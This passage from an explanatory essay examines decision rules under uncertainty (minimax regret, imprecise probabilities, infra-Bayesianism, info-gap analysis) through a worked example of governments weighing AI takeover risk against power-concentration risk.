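Savage was more cautious about his own rule. He considered it a rule of thumb, acceptable when the largest regret is small compared with what people risk under the other serious options. Someone could then defend the chosen option by pointing to its limited possible loss, which a critic couldn't do for any rival. Savage expected this to happen mainly when people can easily gather useful evidence. Mix only partly meets the condition. Its largest regret is half that of the other options, but 25 points on a scale of 100 is still a large loss, and evidence about a permanent takeover may not be easy to gather. In the preface to the 1972 edition, Savage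 went further and listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

Savage also proposed a version of the rule for groups whose members have the same values but different probabilities. For each option, each member uses their own probabilities to calculate how much expected value the group would lose by choosing it instead of that member's favourite. The group then picks the option whose largest loss is smallest.

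This version gives an answer for the ministers who put p at 0.20 and 0.80. If p is 0.80, the group would lose 30 points by choosing Disperse and 13 by choosing Mix. If p is 0.20, it would lose 30 by choosing Centralise and 7 by choosing Mix. The group should choose Mix because its largest possible loss is 13 points, compared with 30 for either of the other options.

Savage called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or a hundred do. Members can also gain by lying. Suppose the minister who worries more about misalignment puts p at 0.60 instead of 0.80. If both ministers are honest, the group still chooses Mix. But the minister at 0.20 could pretend to be certain that alignment is manageable. That minister would then appear to lose 15 points under Mix, while the other would lose only 10 under Disperse, so the group would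 choose Disperse.

Evidence can make a compromise easier even if it changes nobody's mind. In another of Savage's examples, Peter and Paul must bet together on how a large electorate voted. Peter is certain that 55% voted for a measure, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against it. Before betting, they can look at a random sample of 1,001 ballots. Both should agree in advance to bet on whichever side has the majority in the sample, because each thinks the chance of a misleading sample is about 0.0008. The ministers could likewise agree to base their decision on a safety test, provided they agreed on how often the test would be wrong. Savage noticed that after the count, either Peter or Paul will believe that a misleading sample has committed them to a losing bet, and will want to back out.

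### Can an option nobody chooses change the decision?

Suppose an adviser adds an option called *Release all*, under which every developer publishes its model weights without restrictions. It scores 10 if alignment is hard. If a power grab is the main danger, it scores 100, because nobody can gain an advantage from exclusive access. The other options' scores stay the same, but some of their regrets rise.

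| Option | Regret if alignment is hard | Regret if a power grab is the main danger | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Centralise | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Disperse | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Mix | 25 | 55 | 55 |
| Release all | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Maximin still picks Mix, but minimax regret now switches to Disperse, even though the government doesn't choose Release all. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this feature of minimax regret in 1954. Savage compared it to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken.

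The principle at stake is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option shouldn't change the choice unless the decision-maker picks the new option. Removing an option can also change how a player who minimises regret ranks the others. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), such a player is indifferent between three actions, but prefers one of the remaining two when the third is removed.

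Lobbyists could exploit this problem. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in some state, someone can make minimax regret pick that option by inventing another, provided they can give the invented option any scores they like. A supporter of Centralise could propose a secret state laboratory that scores 100 if alignment is hard and 0 if a power grab is the main danger. Adding the laboratory to the original three options raises the largest regret of Mix to 55 and that of Disperse to 80, while Centralise stays at 50 and wins. If the table includes both the laboratory and Release all, the rule picks Mix again.

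National Grid ESO, which then operated Britain's electricity system, faced this risk when it used minimax regret in its yearly assessment of which network reinforcement projects to start. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three possible projects, X, Y and Z. The rule recommends only Y when all three are available, but both X and Y when Z is unavailable. The firm behind X could therefore lose a contract because Z was an option, even though Z is never built.

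Savage replied that the rule doesn't claim to find the best option, so a shift of this kind is less absurd than it looks. It is even natural in a group that has to compromise. For example, a banquet committee about to settle on chicken might agree on duck after learning that goose is available. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, answers Chernoff by denying that independence is a virtue in itself.

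Regret is also meant to measure missed opportunities, and Release all creates a new one. Before it was available, choosing Mix meant giving up at most 15 points if a power grab was the main danger. Now it means giving up 55. Someone who cares about missed opportunities has a reason to reconsider Mix, unless no government could or would carry out Release all, in which case it doesn't belong in the table.

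Economists have also defended minimax regret by proposing axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable pattern of choices might satisfy, and proving that only minimax regret satisfies them all. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) brings together several such results. Anderson and Zachary describe eight axioms from Stoye's work that imply minimax regret. One of them replaces full independence with a weaker condition. If a new option is never strictly the best in any state, adding it can't change the choice unless the decision-maker picks it.

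Under this axiom, a lobbyist who proposes a new option can change the choice only if that option beats every existing one in at least one state, and officials can ask for evidence that it would. A new policy scoring 30 if alignment is hard and 50 if a power grab is the main danger would leave the choice of Mix unchanged, because in each state some existing option scores higher. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that the axiom also rules out decoys, options that another option dominates. The axiom is still in use, including in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), which extends the theory to choices made after seeing data.

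The axioms are a less persuasive reason to prefer minimax regret to every other rule. *Maximin Safety* defends a rival rule that compares each outcome with the worst one available in the same state, instead of the best. The rival's axioms are nearly the same as those of minimax regret, and the paper describes the two rules as about equally reasonable.

Stoye treats violations of independence as a sign that a person perceives ambiguity, or uncertainty they can't attach probabilities to. Anderson and Zachary support this connection with a theorem that, under mild conditions, any rule that uses only regrets and satisfies independence amounts to expected value with some set of probabilities. A government that wants to use regret without naming probabilities therefore has to accept that its choice may depend on options it rejects.

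### Do extinction and tyranny fit on one scale?

Minimax regret compares a gap in one state with a gap in another, so the scores have to use the same units throughout. This is hard to achieve when the risk is extinction in one state and tyranny in the other.

Suppose an adviser argues that the hard-alignment state matters 1,000 times as much as the table implies, because extinction would end all future generations. Multiplying that column by 1,000 gives Disperse a regret of 50,000 and Mix a regret of 25,000. The largest regret of Centralise is still 50, so minimax regret recommends Centralise, however unlikely hard alignment is. If p were one in a million, the expected value of Disperse would be about 60 and that of Centralise about 10, but minimax regret would still recommend Centralise.

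Much smaller changes to the multiplier also change what minimax regret recommends. It picks Mix only if the multiplier is between 0.3 and 2, Centralise if it is above 2, and Disperse if it is below 0.3. The earlier views on w, the badness of a power grab relative to an AI takeover, ran from 0.1 to above 1, which is a proportionally wider range.

Savage accepted that people's values are often too vague to write down exactly, but he regarded this as a difficulty for numerical values in general. Expected value also needs a common scale. Savage described three situations where the difficulty is manageable. Sometimes a simple quantity, such as money or lives, is a good enough measure of value. Sometimes rough information about the scores is enough to find the answer. Sometimes a venture can only succeed or fail, so the decision-maker can score success as 1 and failure as 0.

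Lives saved would be a poor measure, since a dictatorship might kill few people and still be a catastrophe. Scoring only success and failure would treat extinction and tyranny as equally bad, and whether they are is one of the points in dispute. A rough range for the multiplier is more promising, because officials who accept the other scores only need to agree that it lies between 0.3 and 2 to choose Mix.

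The objection is more serious for minimax regret than for expected value. In an expected-value calculation, a low enough probability can offset very large stakes. Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, so anyone who can describe a sufficiently terrible state can control the decision. Maximin uses only a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best, so the size of the gaps between them doesn't matter. But people who disagree about w may also disagree about that ranking.

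### Does the list of states replace probabilities?

A government could limit the influence of extreme stakes by leaving far-fetched states out of the table, but it would have to judge which states are too unlikely to include. Anderson and Zachary argue that minimax rules often replace an arbitrary set of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

Adding a single state to the main example can change the recommendation. Suppose one minister adds a state in which alignment is so hard that shared safety rules are useless and only strict control helps. Centralise scores 60 in this state, Disperse 0 and Mix 5. The largest regret of Mix rises to 55, and minimax regret picks Centralise. Suppose the other minister instead adds a state in which a few developers capture the body that enforces the shared rules and use it to take power. Centralise and Mix both score 5 in this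 state, Disperse scores 60, and minimax regret picks Disperse. Maximin makes the same switch in each case. Although the ministers have stopped arguing about p, they now have to argue about which of these states to include.

A long list of scenarios doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the government is choosing a single quantity, such as the share of computing power to put under central control. If costs in each scenario rise steadily on both sides of that scenario's best setting, and the minimax choice is unique, Anderson and Zachary prove that some pair of scenarios determines the choice. Even if analysts listed 50 scenarios, the government would make the same choice using only those two. With n quantities to choose, it needs at most n + 1 scenarios.

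Minimax regret also ignores anything people know about the likelihood of the states on the list. In the first edition of his book, in 1954, Savage gave the example of an even-money bet that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. A person who takes the bet and loses has the same regret as one who declines and misses a win. Minimax regret therefore gives no reason to decline, and if the person can choose at random, it recommends tossing a coin. Savage thought his readers would consider betting against obsolescence a very sound investment.

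Dominitz and Manski agree that the choice can vary markedly with the list of states, but they don't think the list has to be arbitrary. Researchers can use evidence and well-supported theory to decide which states are possible. One mistake is to rule states out on weak grounds, which Manski calls "incredible certitude". A minister who lists only the hard-alignment state, for example, will wrongly conclude that Centralise dominates everything else. Another is to ignore credible information and treat almost anything as possible. Dominitz and Manski admit that "credible" is a vague word, and there is less evidence for judging what is credible about future AI than in the medical and survey research they usually do.

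Both rules have one advantage over giving every state the same probability. Their results depend on which possibilities are in the table, but not on how finely analysts divide them. Suppose analysts divide the hard-alignment state into five versions with identical scores. The lowest scores and largest regrets stay the same, so Mix is still the choice under both rules. With equal probabilities, however, the chance that alignment is hard would rise from 1/2 to 5/6, and the option with the highest expected value would change from Mix to Centralise.

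Halpern and Leung suggest weighting hypotheses instead of sorting them into possible and impossible. They multiply each hypothesis's regrets by a weight between 0 and 1, so a doubtful hypothesis can count for less without being excluded. In the simplest case, each state is its own hypothesis. If the state in which shared rules are useless has a weight of 0.5 and the two original states have a weight of 1, the regret of Mix in the added state falls from 55 to 27.5 and the government chooses Mix again, as it would for any weight below about 0.91. The ministers would still have to judge the added state's weight, but they could disagree widely about it and choose the same policy.

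## What follows if probabilities are given as ranges?

Maximin and minimax regret ignore whatever a government knows about the odds. Experts who can't agree on p, the probability that alignment is hard, may still agree that it is well above 1% and well below 99%. A set of probabilities represents this partial knowledge by including every probability consistent with the evidence. In the main example, suppose the government's advisers conclude that p could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 and see no good reason to narrow the range.

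### Why refuse a single number?

John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that people can't always say which of two probabilities is larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* traces the idea from Keynes to Peter Walley, whose 1991 book made "imprecise probabilities" its usual name, and to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that an exact judgement can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence. In his 1974 paper *On Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi wanted a theory that would serve moral and political decisions as well as gambling.

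In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) calls a probability indeterminate when someone has weighed the evidence and concluded that it supports no single number. This differs from having a definite probability in mind but being unable to state it exactly, and the difference affects which options a person can defend.

A single number also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that landed heads in about half of 100 tosses with a coin nobody has seen tossed. The probability of heads might be 0.5 for both, but many people would rather bet on the familiar coin. Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference appears with new evidence, since one more toss should barely change anyone's opinion of the familiar coin. In the online discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise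 probabilities*, a commenter similarly prefers to start with one probability and add notes on how easily it would change. Such notes describe the difference between the coins, but someone who maximises expected value still has no reason to prefer betting on the familiar one.

In a well-known problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for each colour can justify both choices, because preferring red to blue implies that red is more likely, and adding yellow to both bets can't reverse that. With a set of probabilities, the chance of red is 1/3 and the chance of blue is anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning will make both choices,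 since that chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, but 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Some economists suspect a simpler explanation, that people offered a bet on unknown odds assume somebody has rigged them.

Sets also represent disagreement better than averages do. Suppose two advisers agree that an AI takeover and a power grab are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their probabilities gives 1/2 for each event and 5/18, or about 0.28, for both happening, but if the events were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25. The averages therefore imply that each catastrophe is more likely if the other happens, which neither adviser believes.

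Even exact estimates can lead to a range. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the average estimates were 17% for misalignment and 18% for power centralisation. An analyst who accepts both figures but doesn't know how the two risks are related can say only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 18% and 35%.

### Three rules for choosing

When p is a range, each option has a range of expected values. As p rises from 0.3 to 0.7, Centralise rises from 28 to 52 and Disperse falls from 48 to 32, while Mix stays at 45. A government can use one of three rules to choose between these ranges.

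Under the *worst-case expected value* rule, a decision-maker finds each option's lowest expected value across the probabilities in the set, then chooses the option for which it is highest. In symbols, the chosen option a maximises the minimum of E(a, p) over all p in P, where E(a, p) is the expected value of option a at probability p and P is the set.

*E-admissibility*, which Levi defends, permits an option a if and only if it is best for at least one probability p in the set P, meaning that E(a, p) ≥ E(b, p) for every rival b.

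*Maximality*, which Walley favoured, permits an option a unless a single other option b has a higher expected value, E(b, p) > E(a, p), under every probability distribution p in the set P.

| Option | Expected value at p = 0.3 | Expected value at p = 0.7 | Lowest expected value | Best when p is |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Centralise | 28 | 52 | 28 | above 0.583 |
| Disperse | 48 | 32 | 32 | below 0.375 |
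| Mix | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0.375 to 0.583 |

Maximizing worst-case expected value selects Mix. E-admissibility permits all three options, since each is best for some probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Maximality permits them too, because if an option is strictly best for some probability in that range, no other option beats it for every probability in the range.

Expected value and maximin are both special cases of worst-case expected value. If the set contains only one number, the rule maximises expected value. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, an option's lowest expected value is its lowest score, so the rule becomes maximin. For ranges in between, the rule can avoid some of maximin's excesses. Maximin ranked a halt, worth 25 in both states, above Disperse. With p no higher than 0.7, Disperse has an expected value of at least 32, so worst-case expected value picks Disperse.

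In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule. One of them, certainty-independence, requires that a preference between two options still hold when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same guaranteed outcome. Another, uncertainty aversion, requires that anyone indifferent between two options consider a lottery between them at least as good as either. In the main example, a lottery can be better because each policy does well where the other does badly. Tossing a fair coin between Centralise and Disperse gives an average score of 45 if alignment is hard and 35 if a power grab is the main danger. The coin toss has a lowest expected value of 38, compared with 28 for Centralise and 32 for Disperse. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms and a few better-known ones chooses as if ranking options by their lowest expected value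 over some set of probabilities.

E-admissibility and maximality allow the government to choose any of the three policies, and a modest improvement to one of them doesn't change that. If better auditing raised Mix's score from 45 to 47 in both states, Disperse would still be best at p = 0.3 and Centralise at p = 0.7. Mix would have to score more than 52 to rule out both. The government can reduce its options under these rules only by finding evidence that narrows the range. If it learned that p was between 0.6 and 0.8, all three rules would allow only Centralise.

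Some theorists think the permissive and decisive rules answer different questions. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses a single set of probabilities for both. It calls a preference "objectively rational" if every probability in the set supports it, and "subjectively rational" if it follows from comparing worst-case expected values. The government therefore has no objectively rational preference between any two of its policies, but it can still defend Mix as its own cautious choice. Levi similarly lets the government exclude every option that isn't best under any probability in the set and then use the lowest expected value as a tie-breaker, which again selects Mix.

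### A compromise that is never best

Mix does well because it is a strong compromise. Suppose instead that the shared safety rules are badly enforced, and the only middle course is a *weak compromise* that scores 38 if alignment is hard and 36 if a power grab is the main danger. Its expected value is 36 + 2p, which ranges from 36.6 to 37.4.

Worst-case expected value still picks the compromise, whose worst case is 36.6, compared with 28 and 32 for the other two options. Minimax regret also picks it, because it falls at most 32 points short of the best option, while the other two can fall 50 short. The compromise is also maximal, meaning that no other option beats it across the whole range, since Centralise does worse at p = 0.3 and Disperse does worse at p = 0.7.

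But no probability makes the compromise the best option. Centralise and Disperse are each worth 40 at p = 0.5, and at any other p one of them is worth more than 40, while the compromise is never worth more than 38. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore reject it whatever they believed about alignment, and E-admissibility also excludes it. Maximality permits it because that rule compares options in pairs, and the compromise can do at least as well as Centralise at one probability and Disperse at another.

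*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, uses an example with the same structure. One option pays 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the other, another pays the reverse, and a third always pays 0.4. If the probability of the first state is between 0.25 and 0.75, maximizing the worst-case expected value means choosing the third option, although at every probability one of the other two has an expected value of at least 0.5.

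Levi thinks such a choice is a mistake. He argues that just as a person shouldn't accept a claim they have ruled out as false, they shouldn't choose an option that isn't best under any probability they take seriously. Maximality also discards useful information, because it permits both the original Mix and the weak compromise, although Mix is best for a wide range of probabilities and the compromise for none.

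If the advisers have a definite p in mind but can't state it exactly, the compromise is certainly an error, because either Centralise or Disperse is better at the true value. Only someone who thinks the evidence supports no single value of p can defend the compromise.

Even that defence is weaker if the government can choose at random. A lottery with a 40% chance of Centralise and a 60% chance of Disperse has an average score of 40 in both states, so it does better than the compromise in either one. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, makes the same point with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Maximising worst-case expected value means choosing a bet that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails, but a suitable lottery between two of the other bets pays an average of 2.4 either way. Walley had proved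 that E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options if every lottery between options is available and the set of probabilities includes its endpoints.

The lottery is worth 40 even though it ends in either Centralise or Disperse and could leave the country with a score of 10 or 20, because the scores already reflect how the government feels about gambles with known odds. A stronger objection is that, in practice, few governments could toss a coin over who controls advanced AI and expect the losing side to accept the result. Levi also thinks real decisions rarely allow every possible lottery, so his case against the compromise has to rest on the principle that a choice should be best for some probability.

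Under that principle, the choice between two policies can again depend on a third that the government doesn't choose, which was Chernoff's objection to minimax regret. With the lowest expected value as a tie-breaker, Levi's approach picks Disperse when all three policies are available, because the compromise is already ruled out and Disperse has a higher minimum than Centralise (32 against 28). If Centralise becomes unavailable, the compromise is best for some probabilities and has a higher minimum than Disperse, so the approach picks the compromise. Levi accepts this as a result of options being impossible to compare. Worst-case expected value avoids this dependence, since each option's minimum stays the same whatever else is available.

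### Free information and choices over time

Sets of probabilities can also cause trouble when decisions come one after another. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined someone who is about to be offered two bets, in sequence, on the same toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Accepting both guarantees a profit of 5. But if the chance of heads could be anywhere from 0 to 1, each bet on its own has an expected value between −10 and 15. E-admissibility and maximality then permit the person to refuse each bet, and maximizing worst-case expected value requires it.

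Walley had a similar worry, and Levi answered that a person who expects both offers should consider them together. This works for worst-case expected value. Someone who has accepted the first bet will accept the second to secure the 5, so anyone who foresees this will accept the first. A person who had no reason to expect a second offer has been unlucky. Elga originally argued that no rule for sets of probabilities could forbid refusing both bets, but he later acknowledged that some can.

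Planning ahead helps less with free information. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, roughly speaking, free information has a positive expected value for a person with a single probability. This result can fail for a person with a set of probabilities.

Suppose everyone agrees that p is exactly 0.5, and the options are Centralise and Disperse, each worth 40, and the weak compromise, worth 37. An auditor offers a free report on whether alignment is hard. The auditor will report the truth if honest and the opposite if corrupt. All anyone knows about the auditor is that the chance of honesty is between 0.1 and 0.9, whichever state is true.

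If the report describes alignment as hard, p becomes the chance that the auditor is honest, and if it describes alignment as manageable, p becomes the chance that the auditor is corrupt. Either chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, so an exact probability has widened into a range, an effect known as dilation. The lowest expected value is now 16 for Centralise, 24 for Disperse and about 36 for the compromise, so a government using worst-case expected value will pick the compromise whatever the report contains. Before reading the report, the government values that choice at 37 and Disperse at 40, so it would give up as much as 3 points to avoid seeing a free report.

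The spread is less strange than it looks, because two officials with different but exact opinions of the auditor would agree on 0.5 at first and disagree after reading the report, without either reasoning badly. The problem comes from applying worst-case expected value to the spread. E-admissibility would never lead the government to choose the compromise, so it avoids this particular loss. Troffaes notes that Seidenfeld, one of Levi's co-authors, had already argued against worst-case expected value in problems with several steps.

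The government could instead commit in advance to Disperse and ignore the report. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of how AI agents should reason when none of their hypotheses fully describes the world, builds this kind of consistency into learning. An infra-Bayesian agent uses worst-case expected value, but when an observation rules out some possibilities, it still counts the value its plan would have had in them. After a report that alignment is hard, it would therefore compare plans that cover both possible reports. Choosing Disperse after either report guarantees an expected value of 40, while switching to the compromise after this report and keeping Disperse after the other guarantees only about 30. The agent therefore keeps to Disperse, but this consistency requires it to give weight to a report it knows it didn't receive.

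A range can also be too wide for evidence to narrow. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, it will still have that range after a test that is right 99% of the time, because 0 and 1 represent certainty, which the result would not change. If the range were instead 0.3 to 0.7, the same test would raise it to about 0.977 to 0.996 if it indicated that alignment was hard, and Centralise would be the choice under all three rules. Advisers who want evidence to count must therefore exclude the extremes before they see it.

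### An experiment with a worst-case agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on "bandit" problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms. Each pull pays either 1 or nothing. Arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism sets both probabilities before every pull.

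At worst, arm 1 yields an average reward of 0.3 and arm 2 yields 0.4. The agent therefore always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. It never switches, even if arm 1 keeps yielding more, because a hostile mechanism could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward as soon as the agent tried it. If the mechanism is harmless and the true probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4, always pulling arm 2 yields an average of 0.3 less per pull than always pulling arm 1.

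Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with conventional Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Some of these preferred arm 1 and did much worse in the worst case. But this comparison favors the infra-Bayesian agent. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the permitted ranges would also choose arm 2, since the averages are 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2. The experiment shows that an agent can act on a range without choosing a single probability, but it doesn't show that this works better than choosing a sensible one.

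A further experiment gives a better idea of how much reward agents can lose. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In risky worlds, the arm that gave rewards more often also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. Safe worlds had no such risk. The infra-Bayesian agent did not estimate the probability of being in a risky world, while each Bayesian agent began with a fixed estimate. The table gives the results for Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected value. Regret here is the total expected reward an agent lost compared with the best policy for the world it was in.

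| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right estimate and far better than one with a badly wrong estimate. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent, because it guarded against a danger that was rarely present. This extra regret looks small next to the loss from a badly wrong estimate, but that comparison depends on the size of the catastrophe and the degree of error, both of which Aryal and colleagues chose. The agent also handles only small problems with a few outcomes, so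 the results are weak evidence of how a highly capable system using this rule would behave.

### Futures that nobody has thought of

Using a range for p still assumes that somebody has listed the right states. As Helgeson observes, sets of probabilities relax the demand for exact odds but still rely on a complete table of options, states and outcomes. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that nobody can draw up such a table for the long-term future. For people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live, DiGiovanni concludes that this aim alone usually gives no reason to prefer one strategy to another.

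DiGiovanni begins with the futures people can describe, such as "misaligned AI takes over", and adds a catch-all for everything they haven't imagined. Each description covers many futures. Misaligned AI, for example, might destroy everything people value or leave them a small share of the universe. An analyst therefore has to consider many ways of assigning values and probabilities. One strategy is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every one of these assignments, which is essentially the maximality rule.

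The resulting ranges are very wide for two reasons. The possibilities people think of are a biased sample, shaped by their interests, their friends and their wish to act, and nobody knows the direction of the bias. Dividing the future into finer categories doesn't narrow the ranges enough, because each category still contains good and bad possibilities that nobody can weigh against each other.

DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. The model has four long-term outcomes: permanent rule by rogue AI, by benevolent humans or by malevolent humans, and a catch-all for everything else. In one calculation, the research lowers the chance of rogue AI rule by 2 percentage points and raises the chances of benevolent human rule by 1 point, malevolent human rule by 0.1 and the catch-all by 0.9. The future is worth 0.7 under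 rogue AI, −0.2 under malevolent humans and 0 under the catch-all. The research then has a net benefit of 0.0058 if the future is worth 2 under benevolent humans, but a net harm of 0.0122 if it is worth only 0.2.

In other calculations, the sign changes because the research is assumed to make AI companies complacent, or to make outcomes in the catch-all more likely. DiGiovanni admits that the numbers are invented, but thinks single figures would be even more arbitrary than ranges.

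The same reasoning applies to trading takeover risk against concentration risk. The measure discussed earlier lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 4 percentage points and raises the chance of a power grab by 6. DiGiovanni's ranges for the value of the future are 0 to 1 under rogue AI, 0.2 to 2 under benevolent humans and −0.5 to 0.1 under malevolent humans. If a power grab would lead to malevolent rule, and benevolent humans would rule whenever neither event happened, the measure's net effect ranges from a gain of 0.002 to a loss of 0.11. Even with exact probabilities, an impartial altruist who accepted these ranges would have no reason to favour either adopting the measure or rejecting it.

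Greaves and MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, reject ranges this wide. They don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk does almost no good for the money. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how often such work could backfire. The rules for making decisions with sets of probabilities can't settle this disagreement about what counts as reasonable.

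Another problem is that DiGiovanni's model lets the value of each outcome vary independently, even though many of the same unknowns affect several outcomes at once. If human and AI rulers would face similar problems in settling space, for example, evidence that made one future look worse would often make the other look worse too. The gain of 0.002 in the calculation above requires benevolent human rule to be worth only 0.2, a tenth of its highest value, while malevolent rule is at its highest value. An analyst who thought that combination implausible could exclude it and conclude that the measure was harmful. To defend indeterminacy, DiGiovanni would need to show that, after such exclusions, enough combinations remain in which the measure is beneficial and enough in which it is harmful.

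The argument may also apply too widely. Saving a child's life today affects population growth, technology and politics for centuries, so an impartial altruist would have to suspend judgement about saving the child too. Some people will take this as evidence that the ranges are too wide or that maximality is too permissive. DiGiovanni could accept the conclusion and say that the reasons for saving the child don't depend on its effects over millions of years. People could likewise oppose a coup because it violates rights, without forecasting its consequences for the distant future.

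DiGiovanni grants that narrower goals are less sensitive to unimagined possibilities. A government that wanted only to protect its citizens over the next 20 years could reasonably use much narrower probability ranges, and might find that one policy was best throughout those ranges. But it would leave out most of the harm from a permanent dictatorship or an AI takeover, nearly all of which would come later.

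## How does info-gap analysis measure tolerance for error?

In info-gap analysis, an analyst starts from a best estimate of p, the probability that alignment is hard, and works out how wrong it could be before a policy stops being acceptable. The analyst doesn't have to decide where the range of possible values ends, as advisers who express p as a range do. The method grew out of Technion engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's work on the reliability of mechanical structures, according to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. The "info-gap" is the difference between what people know and what they need to know to decide responsibly.

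### From a best estimate to a tolerance

Ben-Haim, in *Managing innovation dilemmas*, describes three components of info-gap analysis. A system model relates the options and the unknown quantities to outcomes. In *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence and epidemiological uncertainty*, for instance, this model calculates how tuberculosis cases and relapses change over time among people with and without HIV. An uncertainty model sets increasingly wide ranges of error around the best estimate, with no known worst case. A performance requirement sets the minimum acceptable outcome. An option's robustness is the largest error at which it is still guaranteed to meet that requirement.

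In the main example, the system model is the formula for expected value. Suppose the government's best estimate of p is 0.2, which makes Disperse worth 52, Mix 45 and Centralise 22. For an error of h, analysts consider every possible p within h of 0.2. If r is the lowest acceptable expected value, the robustness of option a is

ĥ(a, r) = the largest h such that E(a, p) ≥ r for every p between 0 and 1 with |p − 0.2| ≤ h.

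Disperse does worst at the top of this range, where p is 0.2 + h and its expected value is 52 − 40h. It therefore tolerates an error of (52 − r)/40, up to the point where p reaches 1. If the government requires 44, Disperse tolerates an error of 0.2, so it is acceptable as long as p is no higher than 0.4. Mix is worth 45 whatever p is, so it tolerates any error. Centralise fails even if the estimate is right. The government should choose Mix, which is worth 7 points less than Disperse at the best estimate of p but still meets the requirement if that estimate is wrong.

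If the government requires 48 instead, Disperse tolerates an error of 0.1 and Mix fails outright.

| Minimum required | Error Disperse tolerates | Error Mix tolerates | More robust option |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 20 | any | any | tie |
| 40 | 0.3 | any | Mix |
| 44 | 0.2 | any | Mix |
| 45 | 0.175 | any | Mix |
| 46 | 0.15 | fails | Disperse |
| 48 | 0.1 | fails | Disperse |

The ranking reverses at 45. Someone who maximised expected value at p = 0.2 would choose Disperse in every row, but an info-gap analyst has to know what the government needs before recommending anything.

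Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, regards such reversals as a general feature of decisions under uncertainty. The typical case is an "innovation dilemma", a choice between a familiar option and a new one that looks better but is much more uncertain. People should keep the familiar option if it reliably meets the need and change if it doesn't. A reader of Ben-Haim's online article objected that a firm that can't survive losing $100 would have to reject every plan that might lose that much, however unlikely the loss. Ben-Haim replied that people who know the probabilities should use them. When they don't, a cautious person can accept a modest outcome in return for high robustness, and a bolder one can aim higher and accept less tolerance for error.

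Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust option is often the one more likely to succeed, even though the analyst never states a probability. The simplest case resembles the choice between Mix and Disperse. If the government needs 44, Mix is certain to provide it, so no other option can be more likely to succeed. If the government needs 48, Mix is certain to fail, so Disperse is at least as likely to succeed. This reasoning works whatever the government believes about p, but only because the value of Mix is known exactly. When both options are uncertain, the result holds in many situations but not all. Ben-Haim cites evidence that foraging animals and investors use robust strategies, which suggests that such strategies survive competition. But animals and investors make similar choices many times, while a government may decide only once who controls advanced AI.

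### When the scores are uncertain too

Mix tolerates any error in p only if its scores in the table are exact. Nobody has tried the shared safety rules, so its score of 45 could also be wrong. Suppose Mix's scores can fall by one point for every 0.1 of error in p. Mix is then worth 45 − 10h at worst and tolerates an error of (45 − r)/10. If the government requires a score of 44, Mix tolerates an error of only 0.1, while Disperse tolerates 0.2 if its own scores are still treated as exact. The ranking now reverses at a required score of about 42.7 instead of 45.

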